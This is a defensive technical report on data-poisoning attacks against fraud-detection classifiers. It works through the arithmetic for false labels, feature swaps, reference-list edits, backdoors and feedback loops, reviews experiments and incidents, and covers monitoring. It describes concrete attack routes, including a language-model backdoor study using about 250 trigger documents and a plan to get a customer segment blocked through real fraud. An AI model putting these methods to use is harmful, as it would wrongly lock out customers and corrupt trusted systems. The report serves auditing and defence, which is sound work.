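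Availability poisoning takes much more poisoned data. Raising everybody's odds of being scored as fraud by a factor of 21 would take 200,000 rows falsely labelled as fraud, or 2% of the data. A higher blocking threshold gives some protection. If the company blocked only payments that scored 90% or more, the 400 rows would make it also block payments that used to score above 30%, but few genuine payments score that high.

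By this arithmetic, segments with the fewest frauds should be the easiest to poison. But Gupta and colleagues cite experiments on linear models in which Rose and colleagues (2023) found no correlation between a segment's size and its susceptibility. This may be partly because some segments have more payments near the threshold than others.

### The same rows in boosted trees

Each path through a decision tree ends in a leaf, and all the payments that reach a leaf receive the same value. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* gives the formula:

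leaf value = −G ÷ (H + λ)

G is the sum of (score − label) over the rows in the leaf, H is the sum of score × (1 − score) over the same rows, and λ is again a penalty, 1 by default. XGBoost multiplies the value by a learning rate, 0.3 by default, and adds the result to the logarithm of the payment's odds.

Suppose every payment starts with a score of 0.1% and the first tree gives the segment its own leaf. Before the attack, G is almost zero because the segment has about as much fraud as the score predicts, so the leaf barely changes the score. With the 400 extra rows, G is 20.4 − 420 = −399.6 and H is 20.4. The leaf value is 399.6 ÷ 21.4 = 18.7, which the learning rate reduces to 5.6. That multiplies the odds by about 270 and raises the segment's score from 0.1% to 21%.

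This is ten times too high even for the poisoned data, in which frauds make up 2.1% of the segment's rows. The formula overshoots because H is tiny when scores are close to zero. Later trees correct the error, and after about 20 of them the score settles near 2.1%. The odds are then 21 times what they were, as in naive Bayes. XGBoost has a setting that caps leaf values and may help with extremely imbalanced data, but it is off by default.

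The penalty λ slows the poisoning but does not stop it. At the default of 1, it reduces the first leaf value from 19.6 to 18.7. A λ of 100 would reduce it to 3.3, but each new tree would move the score further in the same direction, and 250 trees are more than enough to reach the poisoned score.

XGBoost chooses splits by their gain, an estimate of how much each one reduces the loss. Before the attack, splitting off the segment gains practically nothing, since its fraud rate matches everyone else's. Afterwards, it gains about 3,700 as a first split, and the default minimum gain required to make a split is zero. Other splits may gain more and come first, but with hundreds of trees, at least one is likely to split off the segment.

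A minimum leaf size gives limited protection. LightGBM's *Parameters* lists a default of 20 rows for LightGBM, another open-source package for boosted trees, which is far below 400. XGBoost instead sets a minimum on H, with a default of 1. At a score of 0.1%, each row adds about 0.001 to H, so a leaf needs about 1,000 rows. The first tree therefore cannot isolate the 400 planted rows, though it can easily isolate the whole segment. Many companies remove this obstacle by giving fraud rows extra weight to make up for their rarity. XGBoost's suggested weight is typically the ratio of genuine rows to frauds, here 999. If scores then start at 50%, a single fraud row adds about 250 to H.

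The content of the planted rows matters more in trees than in naive Bayes, because naive Bayes applies the factor of 21 to the whole segment, whereas trees can learn a different score for each combination of features. If the 400 planted rows resemble the segment's everyday purchases, the trees will score those purchases at about 2% and block hardly any of them. The attacker can get more purchases blocked by imitating the borderline payments, the 2% of the segment that used to score above 4.5%. Only 400 genuine rows are of this kind (2% of 20,000), so a leaf that holds them and the 400 planted rows is at least half fraud, and the model blocks the whole group.

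Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model that minimizes errors in each group using only that group's rows has to pick the group's more common label. Whoever controls more than half of the labels in a group therefore controls the decision for that group. This would take about 20,000 planted rows for the whole segment, but 400 are enough for the borderline group. However, the attacker has to know which payments are borderline, and the trees have to separate those payments from the rest.

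### Other ways in

Someone who can edit existing rows doesn't need to add any. Flipping the labels of 400 genuine payments in the segment multiplies its odds by 21.4, to 420 ÷ 19,600. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that choosing which labels to flip does more damage than flipping at random. At the fictional company, 400 genuine payments picked at random from the whole training set would include, on average, fewer than one from the segment, so flipping their labels would raise its odds by only about 4%.

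An analyst who looks up a payment with a flipped label may see that the label is wrong. To avoid this, an attacker can leave the labels alone and alter the features. *SAGE* (2026) calls this the stealthier option, since each altered row still fits its label. For example, the attacker could take 400 real frauds from elsewhere in the data and change their email provider to the segment's. Checking the labels would not expose the change, because the payments really were fraudulent.

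The segment would then have 400 more rows than before, which someone might notice. To avoid that, the attacker can swap the email providers of 400 frauds outside the segment with those of 400 genuine payments inside it. The number of frauds and the number of payments per provider stay the same. Only the combination of fraud and provider changes, and the segment's odds rise by a factor of 21.4. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, used the same principle against image generators, changing how often two features occurred together while keeping each feature's total constant. They warn that a classifier trained on the generated data can inherit the false association, which matters to a company that buys or generates synthetic fraud examples.

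False labels can also affect the score through category encodings. Models have difficulty using the names of thousands of email providers or merchants directly, so engineers often replace each name with its fraud rate in past data. The 400 planted rows raise the segment's encoded rate from 0.1% to 2.1%. A model that has learned from correct data to associate high rates with fraud will raise the segment's scores as soon as the company recalculates the rates, which may happen more often than retraining.

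Small categories are especially easy to distort. A merchant with 20 genuine payments and 5 false frauds gets an encoded rate of 20%. Many teams smooth the rates, for instance by adding ten imaginary payments with the average fraud rate to each category. This would lower the merchant's rate to 14%, but the same smoothing has almost no effect on a segment with 20,000 rows. LightGBM can process categories without a separate encoding. By default, it applies some smoothing and requires at least 100 rows per group of categories.

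A backdoor needs even fewer rows. The attacker plants rows labelled as fraud that share an odd pattern, such as a particular amount combined with a particular browser version. No genuine payment has the pattern, so no correct labels offset the false ones, and LightGBM's default settings would allow a leaf with 20 such rows. The false-positive rate stays normal until the pattern appears in live payments.

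A thief who wants a payment approved can add the pattern personally. Blocking honest customers is harder because the attacker has to get the pattern into their payments, which requires control of something those payments pass through, such as a shop's checkout page or an update to a shopping app. An attacker who targets a segment of customers doesn't have to alter any live input, because those customers already have the feature that triggers the block. Jagielski and colleagues count this as an advantage of such attacks.

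A poisoned reference list can affect decisions without any retraining of the model. Suppose that 5% of frauds and 0.1% of genuine payments come from disposable email addresses, and that the model has learned this correctly. If somebody adds the segment's email provider to the list of disposable domains, the feature switches from "no" to "yes" for all the provider's customers. In naive Bayes, this multiplies their odds of being classed as fraud by (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.001 ÷ 0.999), or about 53. Adding that one line to a text file raises the odds more than planting 400 rows does. If the company uses the list in a blocking rule, as the fictional company does, the rule blocks every customer of the provider once the next nightly copy is made, whatever their score.

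The last route goes through a pretrained model. Jagielski and colleagues describe a common set-up in which a company keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only the final layer on its own data. The network turns each input, such as a passport photograph, into a list of numbers, and the final layer learns which numbers indicate fraud. If a poisoned network gives one country's passports nearly the same numbers as forgeries, the final layer cannot tell them apart, even if all the company's labels are correct.

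Correct labels limit this attack. If the training data includes many genuine passports from that country, the classifier will learn that those numbers often belong to honest people, and it will lower the scores of both the genuine passports and the forgeries. The attack therefore works best on inputs missing from the company's training data, such as a newly issued type of passport or a backdoor pattern. It also works if the network changes after the company has trained its classifier, because the classifier still applies the rules it learned from the old network's numbers.

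The table compares the routes for the fictional company's segment, using naive Bayes wherever it gives a factor for the odds.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Effect on the segment | Earliest effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added false frauds | 400 new rows | Odds × 21 | Next retraining |
| Flipped labels | 400 existing rows | Odds × 21.4 | Next retraining |
| Swapped features | 800 existing rows | Odds × 21.4 | Next retraining |
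| Category encoding | 400 new rows | Encoded fraud rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1% | Next recalculation of the rates |
| Backdoor | As few as 20 new rows | None until a payment carries the pattern | After retraining, when the pattern appears |
| Reference list | 1 line | Odds × 53, or a certain block if a rule uses the list | Next copy of the list |
| Pretrained model | The network's weights | Depends on the company's own training data | When the servers load the new weights |

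### How a wrongful block becomes a fraud label

The company retrains on recent payments, so the attacker's 400 planted rows drop out of the training data after some weeks or months. Whether the segment's scores then return to normal depends on what the company does with the payments it has blocked in the meantime.

The company never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so it must either assign the payment a label or leave it out of the training data. Suppose that it starts recording every blocked payment as fraud because chargebacks take months to arrive. The poisoned model blocks 2% of the segment's genuine payments. Once the whole training set has been replaced, 2% of the segment's 20,000 genuine rows, or 400, carry a false fraud label, as many as the attacker planted. The odds stay about 21 times too high, so the model keeps blocking the same kind of customer, and each retraining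 repeats the error without further action by the attacker.

This labelling practice does harm even without an attack. A healthy model blocks 0.2% of the segment's genuine payments, which would add 40 false fraud labels to the 20 real ones. The odds would triple, and the model would start blocking payments that used to score above 25%. Those blocks become fraud labels too, and how far this cycle goes depends on how many genuine payments score just below the threshold.

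The loop can also turn a short-lived error in a list into a lasting error in the model. If a false entry on the list of disposable domains blocks the segment for one day, the company turns away about 2,000 genuine payments. If all of them enter the training data as frauds, the segment gets five times as many false labels as the attacker needed in the 400-row example. Even if volunteers correct the list the next morning, the model will keep blocking the provider's customers until the labels age out or someone removes them.

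An attacker can also use the retraining schedule. The survey by Zeng and colleagues includes attacks that shift a credit or fraud model gradually over successive retrainings. At the fictional company, which retrains every night, ten planted rows a night would add up to 400 in 40 days, provided the training data goes back that far. If the company also labels blocks as fraud, the attacker needs to plant fewer rows, because the first wrongful blocks add some of them.

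Having analysts label the blocked payments is safer, but they often have little evidence beyond the features that raised the score. Leaving blocked payments out of the training data breaks the loop, but it also removes the borderline genuine payments that would counteract the poisoned data. It removes most of the frauds the model caught too, so the model may gradually get worse at detecting them. Recording blocked payments as genuine until someone proves otherwise would speed up that decline. The company can get correct labels for these payments only by finding out what would have happened if it hadn't blocked them, for instance by letting a small random sample through.

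## Weighing the evidence from experiments and real incidents

The calculation for the fictional company predicts that 400 planted rows among 10,000,000 could multiply wrongful blocks in one segment by ten. Nobody has published a test of that prediction on a live fraud system. Researchers have poisoned fraud models in the laboratory, but mostly to measure how much fraud gets through. The clearest experiments on wrongful blocking used a spam filter.

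### Stolen transfers that become training data

The most thorough fraud experiments come from the Politecnico di Milano. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) used online transfers from an Italian bank, 583,920 from 2012–13 and 470,950 from 2014–15. Experts had checked both sets by hand and left only genuine transfers. The researchers then added frauds to make up about 1% of each set. The bank supplied a separate file of only 627 transfers with real frauds, so at least 87% of the frauds in the later set were simulated.

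The imagined attacker cannot touch the bank's files or labels. Instead, the attacker has taken over the online banking of 30 customers and can send transfers in their names. The attack runs in rounds:

1. The attacker studies a victim's past transfers and drafts a new one with a plausible amount and time.
2. A stand-in for the bank's model, which the attacker has trained on other data, scores the draft. If the score is too high, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again.
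3. The attacker sends the transfer. If the bank's model flags it, the bank puts the account on hold and the attacker loses that victim.
4. If the transfer passes, the bank stores it as genuine. The model retrains on it a week or two later, and the attacker comes back for more.

Each theft first evades the detector, then poisons its training data when the bank retrains. The researchers simulated two months of these attacks against six kinds of detector. The table shows how much the attacker stole when the bank retrained every two weeks. Each range covers three strategies, from cautious to greedy.

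| Detector | Genuine transfers flagged before the attack | Stolen with no inside knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest combined with an anomaly detector | 9.4% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
| Random forest (many separate trees that vote) | 7.3% | €42,000–65,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €147,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Logistic regression (one weight per feature) | 4.9% | €231,000–300,000 | €362,000–871,000 |
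| Neural network | 4.6% | €218,000–309,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Support vector machine (one straight boundary between the classes) | 4.4% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

The two detectors that lost the least money also flagged more genuine customers than the others did. They may have resisted the attack partly because they flag all customers more readily, which is expensive.

The stored thefts made up about 0.01% to 0.04% of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 200 transfers. The experiments don't show how much of the loss this small amount of poison caused. A stolen €3,000 also raises the victim's average spending, so the next large transfer looks less unusual even to a model that has not retrained. None of the paper's four experiments separates these effects by repeating the attack with the thefts kept out of the training data. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made no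 substantial difference in most cases, although faster retraining should help an attacker who depends on it. The exception was the neural network, where losses to an attacker with full knowledge almost doubled under weekly retraining.

A master's thesis from the same university, Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, gave the attacker control of more features, including the IP address and the recipient's account. It tested eight detectors on 15 victims. With full knowledge and weekly retraining, the attacker stole over €11 million in eight weeks from customers who sent money within Italy, or at least €750,000 per victim. The average transfer in the data was about €1,780. The simulation apparently let the attacker take more than most accounts would hold, so these sums can't be used to estimate real losses.

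The comparison between detectors is more useful. The detector that did best on ordinary test data caught 99.5% of frauds and flagged 0.9% of genuine transfers, yet it lost €10.6 million in the same attack, the second-highest loss of the eight. The support vector machine lost the least, about €5.6 million, but it flagged 17.7% of genuine transfers. A bank therefore can't infer from good test results that its model resists poisoning.

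### An accidental test of false fraud labels

The Milan attacks train a model to let thefts through, not to lock out legitimate customers. Customers still lose access in the simulation, because the bank puts an account on hold when it catches a theft. This happened to 53% to 91% of victims when the attacker had limited knowledge. But these holds follow correctly detected thefts, so they are not false positives.

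The defence that Paladini and colleagues tried is more informative about lockouts. They took genuine transfers, changed the recipient and connection details but kept the amount and time, and labelled the results "fraud". They then retrained the model on the altered transfers it had failed to flag, to show it what a careful thief's transfers would look like. But an attacker who wanted to lock customers out would also plant fraud-labelled rows that closely resemble genuine payments.

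These artificial rows made up 10% to 50% of the fraud examples, depending on the detector. Since real frauds were about 1% of the data, the artificial ones were at most about 1% too. False positives rose by 13% to 83%, which would raise a false-positive rate of 5% to between 5.7% and 9.2%.

This fits the earlier naive Bayes arithmetic reasonably well, since doubling the number of fraud labels doubles everyone's odds of fraud. But the researchers chose settings that kept false positives from more than doubling. An attacker would not have to keep to that limit and could concentrate the rows on one segment.

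However, the percentages may not apply to a live payment system. The Milan models weighted a missed fraud about 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, so their false-positive rates were already 4% to 9% before poisoning. At the fictional company, a rate of 5% would block about 50,000 genuine payments a day. The same planted rows might do less harm at a company that blocks only the payments with the highest fraud scores.

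### Insurance figures that do not fit together

One study does report false positives after an attack. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on 1,000,000 insurance claims, then flipped 5% of the labels and retrained it. The first four rows below are their results. The paper's text never states the share of claims that were fraudulent, so the last two rows show the share implied by those results.

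| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Recall (share of frauds caught) | 88% | 47% |
| Precision | 79% | 38% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Fraud share implied by the accuracy | 20% | 45% |
| Fraud share implied by the precision | 2.1% | 3.5% |

If the false-positive rates were right, poisoning would have multiplied the wrongly flagged claims by more than five. But the results can't all be right. Accuracy follows from the other measures:

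accuracy = fraud share × recall + genuine share × (1 − false-positive rate)

For the clean model, this gives 0.972 = 0.88p + 0.995(1 − p), where p is the fraud share, so p is 20%. The same calculation for the poisoned model gives 45%. Flipping 5% of the labels cannot explain the difference, because it would raise a fraud share of 20% to only 23%, even if the researchers had also flipped labels in the test data. The precision figures imply a far lower fraud share. With a fraud share of 3.5%, the poisoned model's accuracy would be about 95%, not 74.5%.

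Genuine claims wrongly flagged as fraud can explain at most about a tenth of the fall in accuracy. The false-positive rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so even if every claim were genuine, these errors would account for only 2.3 of the 22.7 points lost. If 20% of claims are fraudulent, they account for 1.8 points and missed frauds for another 8.2, leaving 12.7 points unexplained.

The paper's results also call for caution because it describes the attack in one place as flipping 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another as flipping 5% of fraud labels. The difference matters because relabeling frauds as genuine would make the model more lenient and should not produce more false positives. Random flips in both directions shouldn't do this much damage either, because in most groups of similar claims, the 95% of labels that are still correct would outnumber the flipped ones.

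The paper's image experiment raises a similar doubt. The researchers poisoned two classes, cats and dogs, out of ten equally common ones. Misclassifying every cat and dog would lower accuracy by at most 20 points, but the reported loss is 27.2 points, so accuracy on the other eight classes must have fallen too. According to the abstract, several defences restored accuracy by 15–20% on average, but the results section reports no test of them. An auditor should not use these figures to estimate how many customers a poisoning would lock out.

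### An early demonstration with online orders

Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* (2021) describes an older and much smaller demonstration on models that predict whether a customer will pay for an order. The experimenters generated a small artificial dataset and used an optimisation method to find the most damaging points to add. Adding 100 poisoned points cut a linear model's accuracy from 91.5% to 56% and a support vector machine's from 95% to 81.5%. Attacks on chosen predictions needed only 21 points for the linear model and 12 for the support vector machine.

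The article doesn't give the size of the dataset, so readers can't work out what share of it those counts represent. It equates 50% accuracy with flipping a coin, which suggests the dataset has about as many bad orders as good ones. Fraud is rare in real payments, so the article's accuracy figures are a poor guide to performance there. It also doesn't separate wrongly refused orders from missed frauds.

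Its account of how an outsider could poison the data has held up better. The attacker places orders like any other customer, pays for some and leaves others unpaid. Paying late can change a "fraud" label to "genuine". Someone who wanted to harm a segment could also do the reverse, placing ordinary-looking orders with that segment's features and never paying. The shop would label these orders as fraud, correctly under its own rules.

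Most researchers study only the fraud that gets through. In their survey, Zeng and colleagues divide poisoning of financial AI into six types and list examples of the harm from each in a summary table, such as distorted trading signals and weaker detection of money laundering. None of the six entries includes genuine customers losing access to their money. Zeng and colleagues also warn that private datasets make results hard to reproduce and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks.

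### Teaching a spam filter to block good mail

The best experiment on false positives is a 2008 study of email filtering. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from a user's past mail which words suggest spam. Their "dictionary attack" sends emails that contain a huge number of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter treats their words as signs of spam.

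A simplified calculation shows why this works. The filter scores a word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in genuine mail:

word score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of genuine mail with the word)

Suppose the training mail consists of 5,000 spam and 5,000 genuine messages, and "invoice" appears in one of the spam messages and ten of the genuine ones. Its score is 0.0002 ÷ 0.0022, or 9%. If an attacker then sends 100 emails that contain the word, it appears in 101 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 91%. The same 100 emails do this to tens of thousands of other words.

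In the experiment, the attack emails made up 1% of the training messages. The most effective practical word list, taken from Usenet discussion groups, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of genuine mail. At that point most people would switch the filter off. The researchers also tried a focused attack, meant to stop one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, from reaching its recipient. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the message changed its classification 60% of the time.

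The dictionary attack carries over poorly to payments. An email can contain every word in the dictionary, but a payment has only one country, one email provider and one amount, so a planted payment cannot make every kind of payment look suspicious. Also, half of the mail in the example is spam, but only one in 1,000 payments at the fictional company is fraudulent. Poisoning 1% of the company's training data would take 100,000 rows, ten times the number of real frauds.

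The focused attack is closer to what a fraud team should worry about, because the attacker needs to guess only the features of the chosen customers. The attack emails are also real spam, so checking the labels would not reveal them. The equivalent for payments is to commit real fraud. A criminal with 400 stolen cards could open email accounts with the small provider from the earlier example, buy everyday goods and wait for the chargebacks. The fraud labels would be correct, and the attacker would never have touched the company's database. The fraud team might even complete the attack by responding to the wave of fraud with a rule that blocks the provider.

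The attack by Carlini and colleagues on an image safety filter, described earlier, also deliberately caused false positives. But it targeted single images, and locking out a whole segment would require the error to spread to payments the attacker has never seen.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best-known recent result on poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), concerns language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), on text that included documents in which a short trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents made models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 did not do so reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents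 made up about 0.00016% of its training text.

The number now appears in general advice to companies. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, puts it at fewer than 300 files and presents it as an enterprise security concern. A fraud team should be careful about applying it to its own systems.

The trigger phrase appeared nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text did not dilute the association. A backdoor in a fraud model works the same way if no genuine payment carries the trigger. In that case, the absolute number of planted rows probably also matters more than their share of the data. The exact number does not carry over from language models to boosted trees, because the two learn very differently.

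To poison an existing segment, an attacker needs more planted rows as the segment's real data grows, because the real payments offset the planted ones. In the earlier example, adding 400 false frauds to 20 real ones raised the odds by a factor of 21. If the company had twice as much data of the same kind, the segment would have 40 real frauds, and the same 400 false ones would raise the odds by a factor of 11. The attacker would need 800 to keep the original effect.

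The symptoms also differ. A chatbot that suddenly writes nonsense attracts attention, while a wrongly declined payment looks like any other declined payment.

### The nearest real cases

No financial firm has publicly confirmed that poisoned data, open-source or otherwise, caused its fraud system to lock out customers. This is only limited reassurance, because poisoning is hard to notice and a bank that found it would have little reason to announce it. Still, the lack of public reports is not evidence that such attacks are already common.

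The closest parallels come from antivirus software, which resembles fraud detection in that companies share data about threats and a mistaken match blocks something harmless. In 2010 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab described an experiment in which it created ten harmless files and marked them as malicious on VirusTotal, a website where security companies compare their verdicts on suspicious files. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies were also calling the files dangerous. Kaspersky complained that its rivals copied its verdicts without checking them.

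In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation by two former Kaspersky employees, that the company had secretly tried for years to make rivals' products delete or disable harmless files. They said engineers inserted malicious-looking code into common, legitimate files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that other antivirus programs would also flag the clean originals. Kaspersky denied it, and nobody has proved that the company was responsible.

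The evidence that someone planted false examples is stronger than the evidence that Kaspersky did. Dennis Batchelder, a Microsoft research director, told Reuters that customers complained in March 2013 because the company's antivirus software had quarantined harmless printer code. The code resembled a file that Microsoft had earlier judged malicious, which someone had made by adding bad code to a legitimate file. Batchelder's team then found thousands of good files that had been altered to look bad. This is the known case closest to a poisoned fraud system, because an outsider submitted false examples through a shared source, an automated system learned from them, and customers lost the use of something legitimate. An auditor can cite the false positives as fact, but should describe Kaspersky's role only as a denied allegation.

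MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by an American non-profit, includes another VirusTotal case, from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a surge in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays). Someone had run a sample through a tool that rewrites a program's code and uploaded the many variants it produced. Antivirus companies classified even the variants that could not run as the same ransomware. The catalogue lists the case as data poisoning, but the uploader and the motive remain unknown, and there is no report of anyone losing access to a harmless program. The case shows that a stranger can get junk samples into shared training data, but it does not show that the samples caused harm.

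Attackers have also tried to poison a classifier through its users' labels. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse of its services, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter into letting spam through. Google counted at least four large attempts within a few months. A fraud system that learns from customers' reports accepts labels from outsiders in much the same way.

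The attacks on software packages and model-sharing sites described earlier ran hostile code or stole passwords. Investigators reported no altered training data, so these attacks belong in a different category from data poisoning.

### Lockouts with no sign of poisoning

In December 2025 a bank in Taipei froze a customer's account after its AI system wrongly flagged the activity as suspicious. The customer protested by making 50 small withdrawals at the counter. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the incident in a database under the title *Bank AI System Error Locks Customer Account, Triggers Public Backlash in Taiwan*. According to one press headline collected there, the bank took a week to lift the freeze.

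The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, calls this a malfunction. The system may equally have been working as usual, since even a model that works properly flags some genuine customers, and most of those cases don't make the news. The entry doesn't mention poisoning, and a single frozen account could not establish it.

A much larger example is Bank of America, which issued the prepaid cards that several American states used to pay unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Fraud against these programmes rose sharply, and in 2020 the bank began to rely on an automated fraud filter instead of proper investigations. The filter froze the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong, many of whom struggled for weeks or months to reach someone who could help. In July 2022 two federal regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency,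 fined the bank a total of $225 million and ordered it to compensate customers.

The regulators blamed the bank's own choices. Its filter treated large numbers of benefit recipients as criminals without anyone tampering with the data. A sudden mass lockout is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. Such lockouts have been traced to badly designed rules, a real wave of fraud and a hurried response to it, but so far not to poisoning. To show poisoning, investigators need evidence from the data, such as altered labels or a reference list that changed shortly before the blocks began.

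### The survey in which 26% of firms report poisoning

One widely repeated statistic suggests that poisoning is already common. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26% of organisations had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. The market-research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,001 information security workers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, from 23 July to 7 August 2025.

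ISMS.online, now called IO, paid for the survey. It sells a platform for complying with security and AI standards, so it benefits when companies worry about such attacks. The answers could still be true, but several features of the survey make them hard to believe.

The survey asked broadly which types of security incident the respondent's business had experienced, and nobody appears to have checked the answers. A press release from IO (2025) defines data poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, which is close to the usual meaning. Neither the release nor the report's description of its method says whether respondents saw that definition. Some may have counted failed attempts, prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads) or ordinary bad data as data poisoning.

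The results also look odd when compared. Only 19% of respondents reported ransomware, which victims notice because the attackers demand money. It would be surprising if more companies had detected poisoning, which is hard to notice and harder to prove. When asked how prepared they were for poisoning, 86% said they could detect it, defend against it and recover from it.

Another answer in the same survey is easier to check. Muncaster reports that 71% of organisations had been fined over a data breach or a violation of data-protection rules within the past year. If that held for the British respondents, about 1,400 of them worked for firms that had been fined. The UK's data-protection regulator publishes its penalties, which number a few dozen a year at most. Either many respondents misunderstood the question or they answered carelessly, so their answers to the poisoning question may also be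 unreliable.

The 26% figure covers every industry and every kind of AI system. Muncaster links it to the spread of language-model systems that companies build for themselves, not to fraud classifiers. IO's statement that poisoned models can undermine fraud detection is a warning about what might happen. If the figure were accurate, about 780 of the respondents would work for organisations with a confirmed poisoning, but the press release doesn't describe any of these incidents.

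Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that experts had previously considered such attacks more theoretical than widespread. The survey it reports is too weak to overturn that view. The 2025 edition was the third in an annual series, but a 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so there is no newer figure for comparison. The 2025 report's chart of changes since 2024 omits data poisoning.

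### Invented banks

Training courses and sales material often illustrate data poisoning with a story about an unnamed bank. The story typically includes an exact number of locked accounts, a poisoned public dataset and a team that finds the cause within days. Such stories are useful for rehearsing a response, and this report uses a fictional company for a similar purpose. But if someone copies the story into a risk assessment without labelling it a scenario, the next reader may mistake it for a real incident.

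An auditor can usually tell a real incident from an experiment by looking for a named firm, a date and a source with first-hand knowledge, such as the firm, a regulator, a court or the investigators. A real incident should also leave some evidence that the data changed, not just that customers were blocked. MITRE ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, and a bank could do the same in its own risk register.

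## Noticing a poisoned model in production

The fictional company cannot count its wrongful blocks directly, because a blocked payment never produces a chargeback. It knows how many payments it blocks, what scores the model gives and who complains. Poisoning can change all of these, but so can a holiday weekend or a real wave of fraud, so the company has to notice the change first and then find out which part of the system caused it.

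### How soon each signal appears

The table lists six signals, roughly from fastest to slowest. Several of the delays listed come from *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, which sorts monitoring methods by their speed and what they miss.

| Signal | First useful reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the score distribution | Minutes to hours | Company-wide figures hide small segments |
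| Disagreement with an older model | Minutes to hours | Both models may use the same bad input |
| Block rate by segment | Hours to a day | Real fraud raises it too |
| Complaints and calls | Days to weeks | Many blocked customers never complain |
| Blocks overturned on appeal | Days to weeks | Reviewers may trust the poisoned score |
| Late-arriving labels | One to four months | Blocked payments never get one |

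To measure disagreement, the company can rescore each day's payments overnight with an older model and count, in each segment, the payments that only the new model blocks. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* recommends keeping a simple, trusted model unchanged for this purpose and sending large disagreements to a person. The company needs to compare the new model with one several months old as well as with yesterday's, because two successive models barely differ if an attacker plants only a few rows a night. The older model will disagree more often even without poisoning, because customers' habits have changed since it was trained.

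Complaints are more useful for account freezes than for single declined purchases, because a customer with a frozen account usually has to call. The call centre has to link each call to the payment concerned, or nobody will be able to see if most of the callers use the same email provider.

Appeals can mislead a company that looks only at the share of blocks it overturns. Among the small email provider's customers, 400 planted rows raised wrongful blocks from 4 a day to 40. The model also catches about two real frauds a day in this segment, so total blocks rise from about 6 a day to 42. If one in ten wrongly blocked customers appeals and wins, the share of blocks overturned rises only from 7% to 9.5%, because most blocks were wrong even before the attack. The number overturned rises tenfold, from about three a week to four a day.

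Counting late labels by segment as they arrive is still useful, because a jump from the usual 20 new fraud labels in a segment to 400 would stand out before the model trained on them.

Monitoring scores and inputs cannot replace this check on labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested three automatic monitors on the IEEE-CIS payments. The monitors reacted in all five monthly windows when the author, Solozobov, added noise to three features, but in none when Solozobov relabelled frauds as genuine and left the features alone, even after the share of payments labelled "fraud" had fallen to 0.2%. The model in this test was never retrained, so the false labels could not affect its scores. At a company that retrains every night, false labels would affect the scores the next day, and a monitor would then have something to detect.

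### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure a shift in scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare each band's share of payments now with its share in a reference period:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here e is the band's share in the reference period, a is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. If no share has changed, the PSI is zero.

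In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the population stability index (PSI) and its usual cut-offs to the credit-scoring writer Lewis in 1994. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 requires an investigation, and one above 0.25 may require a new model.

These cut-offs are far too lax for fraud detection. Take the earlier example in which the fictional company's false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 1%. With just two bands, blocked and allowed, the calculation is:

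| Band | Reference share (e) | Current share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.28% | 1.08% | 0.0108 |
| Allowed | 99.72% | 98.92% | 0.0001 |
| PSI | | | 0.0109 |

A mass lockout produces a PSI about one-ninth of the lowest cut-off. More bands would raise the PSI if lower scores had also moved, but the blocked band is so small that even a large relative change in it adds little. If the model blocked every payment in the email provider's segment, the company-wide PSI would be about 0.001.

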